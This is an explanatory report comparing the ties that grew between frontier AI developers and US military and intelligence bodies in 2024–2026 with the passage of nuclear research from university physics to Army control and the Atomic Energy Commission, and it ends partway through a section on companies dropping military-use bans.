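# How Frontier AI Developers Became Tied to National-Security Institutions, Compared with Nuclear Research from University Physics to the Atomic Energy Commission

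## The two cases and the questions used to compare them

A few American companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and between 2024 and 2026 most of them tied themselves to the parts of government that deal with war, espionage and nuclear weapons. At the start of 2024, several of these companies still barred military use of their products. By late 2026, the armed forces were running commercial models on secret networks and had used them in combat operations, and a presidential order had assigned an intelligence agency to run secret tests on new models. Nuclear physics had earlier gone through a similar change. It was a university subject in 1939, but from January 1947 a federal agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), owned nearly everything in the field that bore on weapons, and contractors ran its laboratories and plants. Officials often compare the two cases,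 and a careful comparison needs common terms.

### Developers, models and weights

A frontier AI developer, which people in the field also call a "lab", is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The main American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI (now part of SpaceX). "General-purpose" means that the same model can draft a contract, look for flaws in software or summarize an intercepted message.

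California put the idea into law in September 2025 with Senate Bill 53. The law defines a frontier developer in three steps, according to the copy in AGORA, an online archive of AI legislation (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A "foundation model" is trained on broad data, designed for general output, and adaptable to many different tasks. A "frontier model" is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later rounds of training. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained or started to train a frontier model.

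Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, passed a quintillion (10^18) calculations a second in 2022, according to the laboratory's *Energy Secretary focuses on American leadership during ORNL visit*. At that speed, reaching the legal threshold would take 10^8 seconds, or a little over three years, of continuous work. AI training uses less precise arithmetic, which machines do faster, so the real figure would be lower. Few organizations can afford this. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described the bill's targets as the developers of "the most powerful and expensive models", and the legislature reserved the heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. A fixed threshold also becomes outdated, and a company can pass it while well behind the leaders. The state's Department of Technology must therefore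 review the definitions by January 2027 and every year after that.

All this computing produces a very large file of numbers, called the model weights. Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly, and afterwards they determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model on suitable hardware without paying for the training. Most customers of the leading American companies never receive the weights. They send requests over a network to servers that hold them, so the developer can change the model or cut a customer off.

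### National-security institutions

A national-security institution is a military, intelligence or nuclear-weapons body of the state, or an office that acts for one. The largest is the Department of Defense, or Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Intelligence Community* lists 18 intelligence agencies, nine of which are part of the Pentagon. One of these is the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign signals intelligence and protects the government's information systems. Of the other nine, the Central Intelligence Agency is independent of any department, and most of the rest belong to civilian departments such as State and Treasury.

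The Department of Energy is also on the list, and it matters here because it makes the country's nuclear warheads. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2024) describes how the department and the Pentagon divide the work. The Pentagon develops and operates the missiles, aircraft and submarines and states what warheads it needs. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous agency within the Energy Department, designs, produces and maintains the warheads at eight contractor-run sites.

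Three of those sites are the weapons laboratories. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *U.S. Nuclear Security Enterprise and Nuclear Weapons Complex Fact Sheet* (2024) lists them as Los Alamos in New Mexico, Lawrence Livermore in California, and Sandia, which operates in both states. Their scientists design weapons and, since the United States stopped explosive testing in 1992, check existing ones largely by simulation. The department has 17 national laboratories in all, and most do other work. Oak Ridge, which began as part of the wartime bomb project, now belongs to the department's Office of Science.

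### What convergence means

In this report, convergence means that developers and national-security institutions come to share money, staff, secrets, facilities and decisions. It comes in degrees and is easy to confuse with an ordinary sale or a takeover.

When the Pentagon buys ordinary software, it and the seller remain separate organizations with separate plans, however much the Pentagon spends. A company that sells the Army a spreadsheet program delivers much the same product that a bank would get. Its engineers see no secret information, and the military has no say in the next version. In a takeover, the state owns the enterprise or commands it. The University of California ran Los Alamos under contract after the war and paid the scientists there, but the AEC owned the laboratory and set its mission.

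An order that President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, falls between these two. It put the NSA in charge of classified standard tests of what a model can do and set up a period in which the government may examine a new model before release, with companies taking part voluntarily. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) emphasizes the "significant institutional architecture" behind the voluntary form, while Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* notes that the order expressly disclaims any power to require a license or advance clearance for a model. Both readings are right, because a spreadsheet vendor faces no secret tests by an intelligence agency, but AI companies can decline these tests, which a company under state control could not do.

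Convergence may give a company more influence over the state's decisions while reducing its control over its own. A developer that works inside secret programs learns what officials want and fear, and officials listen to it when they write the rules.

### Nuclear research, 1939–1947, and AI development, 2024–2026

News of nuclear fission reached American physicists in January 1939. Private foundations and companies then funded university research in the United States, as Blank (2023) recounts in *Before there was Oppenheimer there was Vannevar Bush*. Large-scale federal contracting for weapons research began only in mid-1940. Civilian wartime agencies, chiefly the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), paid for the nuclear work until an Army organization, the Manhattan Engineer District, took it over in 1942–43 and built the bombs. The civilian AEC replaced the Army in January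 1947. The Veterans Breakfast Club's *The Manhattan Project* notes that the name "Manhattan Project" strictly refers to the weapons program that began in late 1942 and excludes the earlier research.

The AI case begins with companies that already had products and customers. In early 2024 several of them still excluded military work in their usage policies, the published rules on what customers may do with a model. They then dropped or narrowed those bans and signed defense contracts. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its workforce access to commercial models. Early in 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over whether the company could limit how the military used its model, Claude. The Associated Press reported in *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead...* (2026) that in October Trump put the head of the intelligence agencies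 in charge of coordinating the federal effort on AI, days after company executives had signed a voluntary accord at the White House. The task force for that effort is called the "Super Intelligence Force". Its name reflects an order of September 29, announced in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), that replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", so federal papers from that autumn may use the newer phrase for the same technology.

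Because the outcome of the nuclear case is known, historians can identify which steps in 1940 and 1941 led to Army control. The AI case is still unfolding, so nobody can yet say what a contract signed in 2025 will lead to.

### The five questions

One question is who pays for the work. In the nuclear case, funding shifted within a few years from foundations and companies to the federal government. For an AI developer, the useful figure is the government's share of its income, because even a large contract may be small compared with what investors and commercial customers supply. This share matters because a company that can do without the government's money can also refuse the government's terms.

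One question is who decides how the technology is used. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) contrasts the president of the United States, who has sole authority to launch nuclear weapons, with the heads of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, who decide when to release models that could eventually contribute to very large-scale harm. Disputes over what a military customer may do with a model it has bought fall between these two arrangements. State law does not settle these disputes; California's legislators excluded "lawful activity of the federal government" from their definition of catastrophic risk.

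One question is who may work there. A private employer can ordinarily hire whomever it likes, but secret work requires a security clearance, which is a government decision, made after a background investigation, that a person may see classified information. Once a project depends on cleared staff, officials can in effect remove a scientist from it, whatever the employer thinks of the scientist's work. The question also covers people who move from government posts into the companies.

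One question is what must stay secret. A company developing AI hides its methods from competitors, and may publish them when that suits it. The government classifies information whose disclosure could damage national security, and a person who discloses it can go to prison. SB 53 already recognizes both reasons for secrecy in AI. It lets a developer black out parts of its published safety documents to protect its trade secrets or the national security of the United States, among other grounds.

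Who owns the technology and the means to make it? For nuclear weapons, the technology was designs, patents and bombs, and the means were reactors and the plants that produced uranium and plutonium. For AI, the technology is model weights and training methods, and the means are specialized chips, data centers and electricity. A state could own the technology and leave the means in private hands, or the reverse. It can also own a facility without running it, which has been the usual arrangement at American nuclear laboratories since the 1940s.

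The answers to these questions can change independently. A government might gain a say over the release of a model it neither paid for nor owns, or it might pay for a lot of computing and leave every decision to the company. A single label such as "nationalized" or "private" would therefore hide most of what has happened since 2024.

All five questions concern American developers. Companies elsewhere also have state ties. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* describes heavy Chinese subsidies to favored industries, including AI, and the French developer Mistral works with France's armed forces.

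### The "Manhattan Project" label

The same commission, a 12-member body that reports to Congress on trade and security, made the most explicit official comparison to the nuclear program. The first of its 32 recommendations, issued on November 19, 2024, was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) before anyone else. The commission defined AGI as systems that are at least as good as humans in every cognitive domain and would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. It proposed that Congress give the executive branch broad authority and money to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies. It also proposed that the secretary of defense give a "DX" rating to items needed for AI development. This is the highest priority in the defense supply system, and suppliers must fill DX orders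 before others. The proposal borrowed the name of an Army program but relied on private contractors, and neither step would create a state laboratory or a military command.

Chris Wright took up the phrase three months later, within weeks of becoming energy secretary. Outside J. Robert Oppenheimer's former house in Los Alamos, he called AI "the next Manhattan Project", according to Laskey in *DOE Secretary Chris Wright Describes AI As 'The Next Manhattan Project'*. At Oak Ridge on February 28, 2025, Wright called for a "Manhattan Project 2". The Department of Energy's *Secretary Wright Leads AI Collaboration Event from Oak Ridge National Lab* (2025) also includes the line "We're at the start of a new Manhattan Project." OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman appeared with Wright at the event, where more than a thousand government scientists tried out commercial models. In November 2025 a White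 House order launched the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department program to speed up research with AI, calling it "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". By July 2026 federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion to the program across 278 projects, according to Stan (2026) in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*.

People use the comparison with the 1940s to argue both for a faster AI program and for an international inspectorate. The commission and Wright use it to describe a race against a rival state, and the money and speed that such a race seems to require. Others have danger in mind. Gibbons, who thinks nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy, lists warnings that compare the risks of advanced AI with those of nuclear war, proposals for an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, and frequent comparisons of AI executives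 to Oppenheimer.

The comparison also has an institutional basis. The Congressional Research Service traces American nuclear weapons work from the Manhattan Engineer District of 1942 to the AEC, then to a short-lived successor, and in 1977 to the Energy Department. It then follows the work to the NNSA, which Congress established in 2000. Wright spoke as head of the department that inherited the bomb program. Several of the laboratories that tested OpenAI's models that February, including Los Alamos and Oak Ridge, date from the Manhattan Project.

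## How nuclear research passed from universities to the Army and then to a civilian commission

Control of American nuclear research changed hands twice within five years, both times with the support of the institution giving it up. The civilian leaders of the Office of Scientific Research and Development planned the transfer to the Army, and in 1946 the War Department urged the Atomic Energy Commission to take over as early as it could.

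Five bodies oversaw nuclear research in turn. The totals for the wartime agencies come from the Department of Energy's *Office of Scientific Research and Development*.

| Body | Start | How it came into being | Money for nuclear work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory Committee on Uranium | October 1939 | Appointment by President Roosevelt | $6,000 in its first outlay |
| National Defense Research Committee (NDRC) | June 1940 | Government order approved by Roosevelt | $0.5 million |
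| OSRD | June 1941 | Executive order | $14.6 million |
| Manhattan Engineer District | August 1942 | Army general order | $2.2 billion |
| AEC | January 1947 | Act of Congress | Regular appropriations |

The NDRC and OSRD together had about $15 million, less than one percent of what the Army had, but their leaders made most of the decisions that committed the country to spending the larger sum.

### From private foundations to federal contracts

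Private foundations continued to pay for most of the university research through 1940. *The Manhattan Project: Making the Atomic Bomb* (Gosling, 1999), the Energy Department's short official history, dates federal interest from October 11, 1939, when the economist Alexander Sachs brought Roosevelt a letter from Albert Einstein. The letter, which Einstein had drafted with the help of the physicist Leo Szilard, warned that uranium might make "extremely powerful bombs" possible and that Germany seemed to be working on them. Roosevelt worried about where to find the money, but agreed the next morning to look into it.

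Roosevelt appointed a committee under Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards, with members from the Army and the Navy. On November 1 the committee recommended buying four tons of graphite and fifty tons of uranium oxide. In February 1940 the government provided the first $6,000 to support Szilard and Enrico Fermi at Columbia University, who wanted to build a "pile". This was a stack of graphite and uranium in which each splitting atom would cause others to split.

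A pile might generate power, but it would be much too big to use as a bomb. For a bomb, physicists needed uranium rich in the isotope uranium-235, which makes up about one part in 140 of the natural metal. It behaves the same chemically as the common uranium-238, so the two could be separated only by their slight difference in weight. One laboratory instrument of 1940 would have needed 27,000 years to separate a gram. Early in 1941, Glenn Seaborg's work at Berkeley opened another route. A pile could turn uranium-238 into a new element, plutonium, which splits even more readily than uranium-235 and which chemists could then extract. Both routes would require factories that no university had the means to build.

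Vannevar Bush, the president of the Carnegie Institution, wanted to organize scientists for war before the United States entered it. In June 1940 Roosevelt approved his proposal for the National Defense Research Committee (NDRC) in a meeting of less than ten minutes. The NDRC had its own money, while the Uranium Committee had depended on the armed forces for funds. Bush removed the military officers from the Uranium Committee. He also barred foreign-born scientists from membership and stopped further publication of uranium research, so civilian scientists had closed the field to outsiders two years before the Army took charge.

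The NDRC worked through research contracts, under which the government paid the costs and scientists stayed at their universities. These were quick to set up, but the NDRC could not have equipment developed and bought on the basis of its findings. It also ranked no higher than the armed services' own laboratories. Bush lobbied for a stronger agency, and on June 28, 1941, Roosevelt set up OSRD within the Executive Office of the President, with Bush as its director. The Department of Energy quotes Bush's later explanation that nothing got done in Washington unless one organized "under the wing of the president".

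At that point Bush still had no good evidence that a bomb would matter in the war. He had asked the National Academy of Sciences to review the program, and its panel reported in May 1941 that a bomb was unlikely before 1945. A second panel in July could not promise any immediate use. Days later Bush received a draft report from the British MAUD Committee, which concluded that ten kilograms of uranium-235 would make an enormous explosion, that existing aircraft could carry the bomb, and that it could be ready in about two years.

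Bush took the British findings to Roosevelt on October 9, 1941, two months before the attack on Pearl Harbor brought the United States into the war. The president told him to find out whether a bomb was possible and what it would cost, but not to begin production without further permission. He also let Bush discuss construction with the Army. A third academy review then broadly confirmed the British view and put the cost of separating enough uranium at $50–100 million. Roosevelt approved on January 19, 1942, in a handwritten note that advised Bush to keep the report in his own safe.

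By then Bush had put three university scientists in charge of research. Harold Urey at Columbia worked on centrifuges and on gaseous diffusion, which pushes uranium gas through a porous barrier. Ernest Lawrence at Berkeley used magnets to separate the isotopes and received $400,000 for this work in December 1941. Arthur Compton at Chicago was responsible for the chain reaction and the theory of the weapon. By early February 1942 OSRD had ten contracts with twelve institutions, worth more than $1 million, and those figures nearly doubled the next month. James Conant, the president of Harvard and Bush's deputy on the project, counted five competing methods and thought OSRD could finish the research on all of them for $10–17 million.

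Compton first funded the work where it was already under way, with Fermi at Columbia, Eugene Wigner at Princeton and J. Robert Oppenheimer at Berkeley. In the spring of 1942 he started moving the pile research to Chicago, into whatever rooms he could find, including a racket court under the grandstand of the university's football field. The University of Chicago's Metallurgical Laboratory, whose name was chosen to conceal its purpose, was itself a contractor but also began paying other institutions for research. *Manhattan District History, Project Y, The Los Alamos Project* (Hawkins, Truslow and Smith, 1961) reports that it subcontracted measurements needed for bomb design to a loose group of institutions that included Purdue, Rice, Stanford and Cornell.

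### Why the Army took over

OSRD's leaders had expected from the start of the war to hand the expensive construction work to the Army. On December 16, 1941, Bush met the vice president and the secretary of war, both members of the small group that set uranium policy. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the government's first public account of the project, cites Bush's memorandum of the meeting for the plan they discussed. OSRD was to push ahead with the physics, engineering plans and pilot plants, at an estimated cost of four or five million dollars, and the Army should take over once full-scale construction began.

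In May 1942 the heads of the uranium work, by then code-named S-1, met to choose among the production methods but found no clear leader. They recommended building pilot plants and planning full production for all of them. The country would have to build several new industries at once, using methods no one had shown to work.

Gosling writes that the project went to the Army because its Corps of Engineers knew how to build on that scale and because the need for security favored one of the armed forces. Access to materials soon mattered as well, because officials in the war economy allotted scarce goods by priority rating and projects with low ratings had to wait. The Manhattan District's *General Priorities Program* (1947), part of the Army's internal record, confirms that the pace of the work depended "to a great extent" on the project's ratings. The DX rating proposed for AI in 2024 relies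 on the same government power to decide which projects get scarce goods first.

In June 1942 Bush and the War Department divided the work. The Army received about $54 million of the proposed 1943 budget to design the engineering, obtain materials and sites, and develop the production processes. OSRD kept about $30 million for university research and pilot plants. On August 13 the Army established the Manhattan Engineer District by general order, with Colonel James Marshall in charge and an office in New York.

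The first months went badly. Marshall, who knew no nuclear physics, postponed buying a production site in Tennessee that the scientists wanted to acquire immediately. The project failed to get a high enough priority for materials, and nobody had the authority to settle disagreements between the Army and S-1. So on September 17 the Army gave the whole project to Colonel Leslie Groves, an engineer who had built the Pentagon. Within two days he had moved to acquire the Tennessee site and obtained a better priority rating.

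To supervise General Groves, Bush set up a Military Policy Committee with the help of Henry Stimson, the secretary of war. The committee had one member each from the Army, the Navy and OSRD, and Bush, a civilian engineer, chaired it. Groves had full executive responsibility but formally worked under the committee's direction. In practice, he held day-to-day power because he controlled the money, the sites and the contracts.

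Groves forced the decisions that the scientists had put off. In November the committee dropped the centrifuge and moved the other methods to full-scale plants, in most cases without a pilot stage. On December 1 Groves told the chemical company DuPont to start designing and building for plutonium production, although no one had yet shown that the central process, a self-sustaining chain reaction, worked. Fermi's pile in Chicago produced the first one the following afternoon.

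Roosevelt approved the full program on December 28, 1942, based on a report that itemized $500 million. The Army then took over the rest of OSRD's role, and officials replaced OSRD's existing contracts with Manhattan District contracts. The encyclopedia article *S-1 Executive Committee* dates the transfer of most production contracts to March 31, 1943. OSRD's part was over for practical purposes by May 1, according to the Department of Energy. OSRD later signed a few more contracts on subjects in which the Army wanted to hide its interest.

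It is hard to name the day on which the government took over nuclear research. Gosling thinks that "no single decision" created the bomb project, and the order of events supports this. By January 1942, before the Manhattan District existed, the government had a science agency reporting to the president, a policy group of senior officials, money, and agreement in principle that the Army would build the plants. Gosling also thinks the earlier steps made Roosevelt's approval in December 1942 inevitable, which is probably too strong. If the British had sent a gloomier report in July 1941, Bush would have gone to the president with two discouraging American reports as well.

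### Los Alamos: a civilian laboratory on an Army post

In mid-1942 bomb design was still a side activity of the Chicago laboratory, which worked mostly on making plutonium. OSRD's program had put Oppenheimer in charge of bomb design that June. He worked from Berkeley with a small group of theorists, while the experiments were spread over many campuses. By October the project's leaders had concluded that bomb design needed its own laboratory in one place. In November they chose the Los Alamos Ranch School, on a mesa about 40 miles by road from Santa Fe, New Mexico.

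Hawkins and colleagues explain that the site's remoteness suited both the Army and the scientists. The Army wanted to keep outsiders away and to keep the scientists from talking to their friends in the profession. The scientists wanted to talk freely with each other, which military practice discouraged, and they were more likely to be allowed to do so behind a fence.

The laboratory's founding document is the *Groves-Conant Letter* (Groves and Conant, 1943), written to Oppenheimer on OSRD letterhead and dated February 25, 1943. It set out two phases. During the first, for research, the laboratory would run "on a strictly civilian basis" under a contract between the War Department and the University of California. The terms would be much like those of an ordinary OSRD contract, and the staff would be treated the same way under the military draft. During the second, for large and dangerous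 experiments, the scientists would become commissioned officers, but the Army never carried out this plan.

The letter divided authority between Oppenheimer and an Army commanding officer. Oppenheimer, as scientific director, was responsible for the research and for secrecy among the civilian staff and their families. The commanding officer, who reported directly to Groves, was responsible for the soldiers, the living conditions and the guarding of the site. The guards were to maintain the precautions Oppenheimer thought necessary. Neither man commanded the other, and the letter contained no procedure for settling disputes between them, only a request for "the closest cooperation".

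The university employed the civilians and handled purchasing and other business under its contract. It had no say in choosing the weapon or deciding what to do with it. Its involvement was secret until September 1945, when the laboratory could first name it publicly. The Army paid, owned the site and set the goal, as the AEC later would. Hiring and daily research ran under an arrangement that looked private, although the university was a state institution.

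The laboratory's civilian form helped with recruitment because a university contract offered scientists familiar terms. *Manhattan*, the Army's own history (Jones 1985), describes physicists, chemists, metallurgists and engineers, some foreign-born, arriving at Los Alamos in early 1943 alongside military specialists. Many had come from other war research and, as Hawkins and colleagues record, already distrusted the military habit of dividing up information.

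### Companies under contract

Companies joined the program before the Army did. In December 1941 Bush put Eger Murphree, a chemical engineer at Standard Oil, in charge of engineering studies and pilot plants. DuPont and the Harshaw Chemical Company made the uranium compound used in the separation experiments, and Westinghouse built a model centrifuge that repeatedly shook itself apart. When the Army became involved, it placed much larger orders with industry.

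DuPont was the most reluctant of the major contractors. Groves began trying to recruit the company in September 1942, and told its managers that the president gave the bomb high priority and that success could affect the outcome of the war. They thought success unlikely, and answered that even under the best conditions plutonium would not be available in quantity before 1945. DuPont eventually agreed to do the work for its costs plus a fixed fee of one dollar, and gave up any claim to patents. Congressional investigators had attacked the company in the 1930s over its profits from the First World War, and its managers did not want to be seen making money from this one.

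DuPont designed, built and ran the plutonium works at Hanford, in Washington State, during the war. Some of the Chicago scientists, who had invented the pile, resented having to hand their technology to a chemical firm because it knew how to run a factory.

At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, a subsidiary of Union Carbide operated the gaseous diffusion plant, and Tennessee Eastman, part of the Kodak group, operated the electromagnetic plant based on Lawrence's work. These firms charged fees of more than a dollar, but the basic terms were the same. The government owned and paid for the plant, and the company supplied managers, engineers and workers. The AEC and its successors kept this government-owned, contractor-operated model.

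The government kept the plants because it had borne the financial risk of building them. No company would have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on processes that might fail, for a product with one possible buyer and no lawful private use.

Gosling compares the Manhattan District with a large construction company that bought land, signed contracts, hired workers and put up houses. Unlike such a company, the District secretly spent hundreds of millions of dollars on untested processes. As long as the White House backed him, Groves could count on funding and make decisions with little regard for ordinary politics. A permanent program needed a law, so he could not keep that freedom for long after the war.

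### The fight over peacetime control

Soon after Japan's surrender, the War Department had a bill ready, drafted by a wartime advisory group called the Interim Committee. President Truman asked for quick passage on October 3, 1945. The May–Johnson bill, named after its sponsors in the two houses, would have created a commission with very broad powers over nuclear work. Groves, Bush and Conant told a House committee that these powers were necessary and that only government control could prevent misuse. Lawrence and Fermi found the bill acceptable, as did Oppenheimer, though he had some misgivings.

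Many of the scientists in Chicago and at Oak Ridge objected to the bill. One objection was that military men could end up running the commission from day to day. The administrator and deputy were meant to be civilians, but the president could in some circumstances appoint military men, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. Another objection was that the bill was vague about peaceful uses. Scientists from several of the laboratories argued that its instructions to promote science and the general welfare were "unimplemented", with nothing to make the commission follow them.

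Secrecy upset the scientists more. *Time* reported that scientists thought the bill reflected the Army's view of the atom as chiefly a weapon, and described "a parade of scientists" testifying against its security provisions. Others went to the press. The critics included Urey, who had run the diffusion work at Columbia, and Herbert Anderson, who had worked with Fermi. Scientists at the wartime sites also started associations, which formed a national federation that autumn and sent members to Washington to lobby. They were effective partly because few members of Congress had met a nuclear physicist, and after Hiroshima most wanted to.

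Senator Brien McMahon of Connecticut secured a special committee on atomic energy and introduced a competing bill. It proposed a commission of five full-time members who could not engage in other business. *The New World, 1939/1946* (Hewlett and Anderson, 1962), the AEC's official history of these years, recounts McMahon's dispute with the Army, Truman's decision to support the bill, Senate hearings in early 1946 and a new conflict in the House. Truman signed the bill on August 1, 1946.

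The dispute over the May–Johnson bill was about how easily officers could come to dominate the new commission and how tightly it would bind research. It was only partly a contest between soldiers and civilians, though people often remember it that way. The bill, like its rival, provided for a civilian commission, and two of its leading defenders, Bush and Conant, were civilians who had run the early program. The scientists who defeated the May–Johnson bill also did not want nuclear work returned to private hands. The bill they supported gave the government a monopoly on the key nuclear materials and created a special category of secrets.

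The armed forces also regained some influence before the act passed. An amendment by Senator Arthur Vandenberg created a Military Liaison Committee, through which the War and Navy departments would advise the commission on defense matters. The final text of the U.S. Congress' *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946) gave the commission four divisions, for research, production, engineering and military application, and required the director of military application to be a member of the armed forces. The president would appoint nine civilians to a General Advisory Committee to advise on science and technology. The act opens with a finding that the bomb's military significance is evident, but that the effect of civilian uses on society "cannot now be determined".

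### The handover

Truman named the five commissioners on October 28, 1946, with David Lilienthal as chairman. Lilienthal had run the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power and development agency. The commissioners had no organization of their own, so the War Department agreed to keep running the project while they learned about it. They held their first formal meeting on November 13 and spent about two weeks touring the sites. An executive order transferred the whole project to them just after midnight on December 31.

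The Atomic Energy Commission's *Initial Report of the Commission* (1947), written four weeks later, lists what they received. The Manhattan District had more than 5,000 direct employees, military and civilian. Its contractors had more than 50,000 people running its installations. The main facilities were these:

| Facility | Purpose | Contractor in January 1947 |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee (59,000 acres) | Uranium separation; general nuclear research | Union Carbide subsidiary, Tennessee Eastman and Monsanto |
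| Hanford, Washington (nearly 400,000 acres) | Plutonium production | General Electric, which had replaced DuPont |
| Los Alamos, New Mexico (45,000 acres) | Weapons research | University of California |
| Argonne, Chicago | Successor to the Metallurgical Laboratory | University of Chicago, with a board from 25 midwestern institutions |
| Radiation Laboratory, Berkeley | Nuclear research | University of California, which owned most of it |
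| Brookhaven, New York (under construction) | General research | Associated Universities, for nine eastern universities |
| Knolls, New York (under construction) | Power from atomic energy | General Electric |
| Dayton, Ohio (under construction) | Research and development | Monsanto |

Even the newest laboratories were largely the Army's work. Before the handover, *Time* reported that the Manhattan District had made good progress on a chain of regional laboratories, run with the help of nearby universities, and had set aside $40 million for research. The commission took over that plan along with the wartime plants.

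Very little changed for employees on New Year's Day. In a message quoted by the Department of Energy, Lilienthal promised them the same grade, pay and work assignment. Colonel Kenneth Nichols, who had run the District under Groves, became acting deputy general manager, and Groves agreed to serve as a consultant. The District's director of operations at Oak Ridge took over the production division. The commission kept the Army's security measures in full force while it considered whether they were adequate.

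Scientists from the wartime program returned as advisers. The General Advisory Committee elected Oppenheimer chairman, and its members included Conant, Fermi, Seaborg and a chemist from DuPont. Truman appointed Carroll Wilson, whom the commission had recommended, as general manager to handle daily management.

The Military Liaison Committee had six members, three from the Army and three from the Navy, under Lieutenant General Lewis Brereton. By January 1947 the committee and the commission were jointly considering not only bombs but also security, research programs and the production of nuclear materials. The commission also decided that its four divisions should plan and review the whole program instead of each running a part of it. It observed that this gave the Division of Military Application a "far more important position" than it would have had by directly running weapons work alone.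 The officer heading the division would therefore have a voice in research and production too. The armed forces kept work that was essentially military in character, but whether this included holding the finished bombs became a matter of dispute.

### Why control moved and the contractors stayed

Fear of Germany, more than anything else, drove the first transfer, from the universities to the Army. It was why Bush would not wait for one method to win, why the Army skipped the pilot plants, and why nobody objected much to the cost. Jones writes of "what was believed to be a desperate race", but Gosling reports that German scientists were little nearer to a bomb at the end of the war than at its beginning, and that the Allies did not learn how little progress Germany had made until 1944. By then the plants were nearly complete.

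The second transfer, from the Army to the civilian commission, had no such deadline. It happened because the wartime arrangement lacked a basis in law, a political campaign had made Army control unpopular, and the Army itself wanted a statute. Secretary of War Robert Patterson pressed the commissioners to take over the properties as soon as possible and release his military personnel. The campaign put a civilian body in charge but did not make the program itself civilian. *Atomic Shield* (Hewlett and Duncan, 1972), the second volume of the official history, describes an "inexorable shift" in the commission's aims from peaceful uses of atomic energy toward weapons. The commission inherited little more than the remnants of the wartime organization in 1947, but by the end of 1952 it had an arsenal and a much larger set of plants.

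The commission was slower to fund university physics outside the big laboratories. In 1947, according to Hewlett and Duncan, it extended a few contracts with the larger universities for applied research that the Army had been financing, and offered little encouragement to anyone else. By 1952 it was supporting hundreds of nuclear scientists in their own laboratories. Much of academic nuclear physics, which had relied on foundation money in 1939, now received federal money from an agency whose main work was producing nuclear weapons.

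Throughout these changes, most of the people doing the work were employed by a university or a company with a government contract. In January 1947 contractors' employees outnumbered the commission's own by about ten to one. Contracts could outlast the agency that signed them. The Los Alamos laboratory's wartime history, which its staff wrote in 1946 and 1947, came out in December 1961. Its title page cites Contract W-7405-ENG-36 with the AEC, which was the University of California's old agreement with the Army and still had its Corps of Engineers number fifteen years after the Army had left.

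## From bans on military use to defense contracts

The University of California and DuPont became nuclear contractors by signing agreements with the government. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had each published rules that excluded some or all military work, so they first had to rewrite those rules or make exceptions to them. All four did so between January 2024 and February 2025. In the summer of 2025, three of the four, along with xAI, agreed to build prototypes for the Pentagon.

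### Four companies change their rules

Until January 10, 2024, OpenAI's usage policy prohibited activity with a high risk of physical harm and listed "weapons development" and "military and warfare" among the examples. The new version prohibited using the service "to harm yourself or others" and gave "develop or use weapons" as an example, but omitted "military and warfare." OpenAI made the change without announcing it, while rewriting the whole page, and The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024) reported it two days later.

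OpenAI spokesperson Niko Felix first said the company wanted principles that were easy to remember and apply. Felix said the new rule still barred everyone, including the military, from using its models to develop weapons or injure people. In a later message, Felix added that OpenAI wanted to pursue some national-security work. The company was already working on cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, and said in a statement in Verdict that it "was not clear" whether the old policy allowed this. The later explanation is more convincing, because the ban on "military and warfare" was already easy to understand but might have covered a project OpenAI had started.

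Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, told The Intercept that the narrower word "weapons" allowed OpenAI to support military operations as long as it avoided weapons development itself. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who had written with OpenAI researchers about the risks of military use, thought the new text put legality ahead of safety, since much weapons work is lawful. Suchman's reading proved correct seventeen months later, when OpenAI accepted a Pentagon agreement that covered "warfighting" with its usage policy still in force.

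In mid-2024 Anthropic kept its general policy but wrote exceptions into its contracts with "carefully selected government agencies". Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government* says the exceptions allowed legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis, for example to combat human trafficking, uncover sabotage or covert influence campaigns, and warn of possible military action. The bans on designing or using weapons, disinformation campaigns, censorship and malicious cyber operations remained. The exceptions covered only models at the second level of Anthropic's own risk scale. Anthropic said it was adapting its terms to the missions and legal powers of governments, and argued that early warning could open "a window for diplomacy".

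Exceptions of this kind are harder for outsiders to follow than a rewritten policy, whose versions anyone can compare online, because contracts are usually private. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* reserves the company's right to agree on different restrictions with certain government customers, and the public learns the details only if the company or the customer discloses them. Anthropic's work with intelligence agencies may also predate the exceptions. Poulson reports in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* that Anthropic had worked with the Central Intelligence Agency and Australia's Office of National Intelligence since at least late 2023.

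Meta lets people download the weights of its Llama models, so it could do little to enforce a ban once someone had a copy. Its acceptable use policy ruled out military, warfare, nuclear and espionage uses. In November 2024 it made Llama available to American defense and intelligence agencies and their contractors, which Gizmodo's *Meta Wants You to Know It Really Loves America* described as a shift away from that policy. Clegg (2024), then Meta's president of global affairs, announced the decision in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* and named 14 partner companies, including Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril. Oracle was using Llama to help technicians diagnose faults in aircraft. Scale AI was adapting it for work much closer to combat, "planning operations and identifying adversaries' vulnerabilities".

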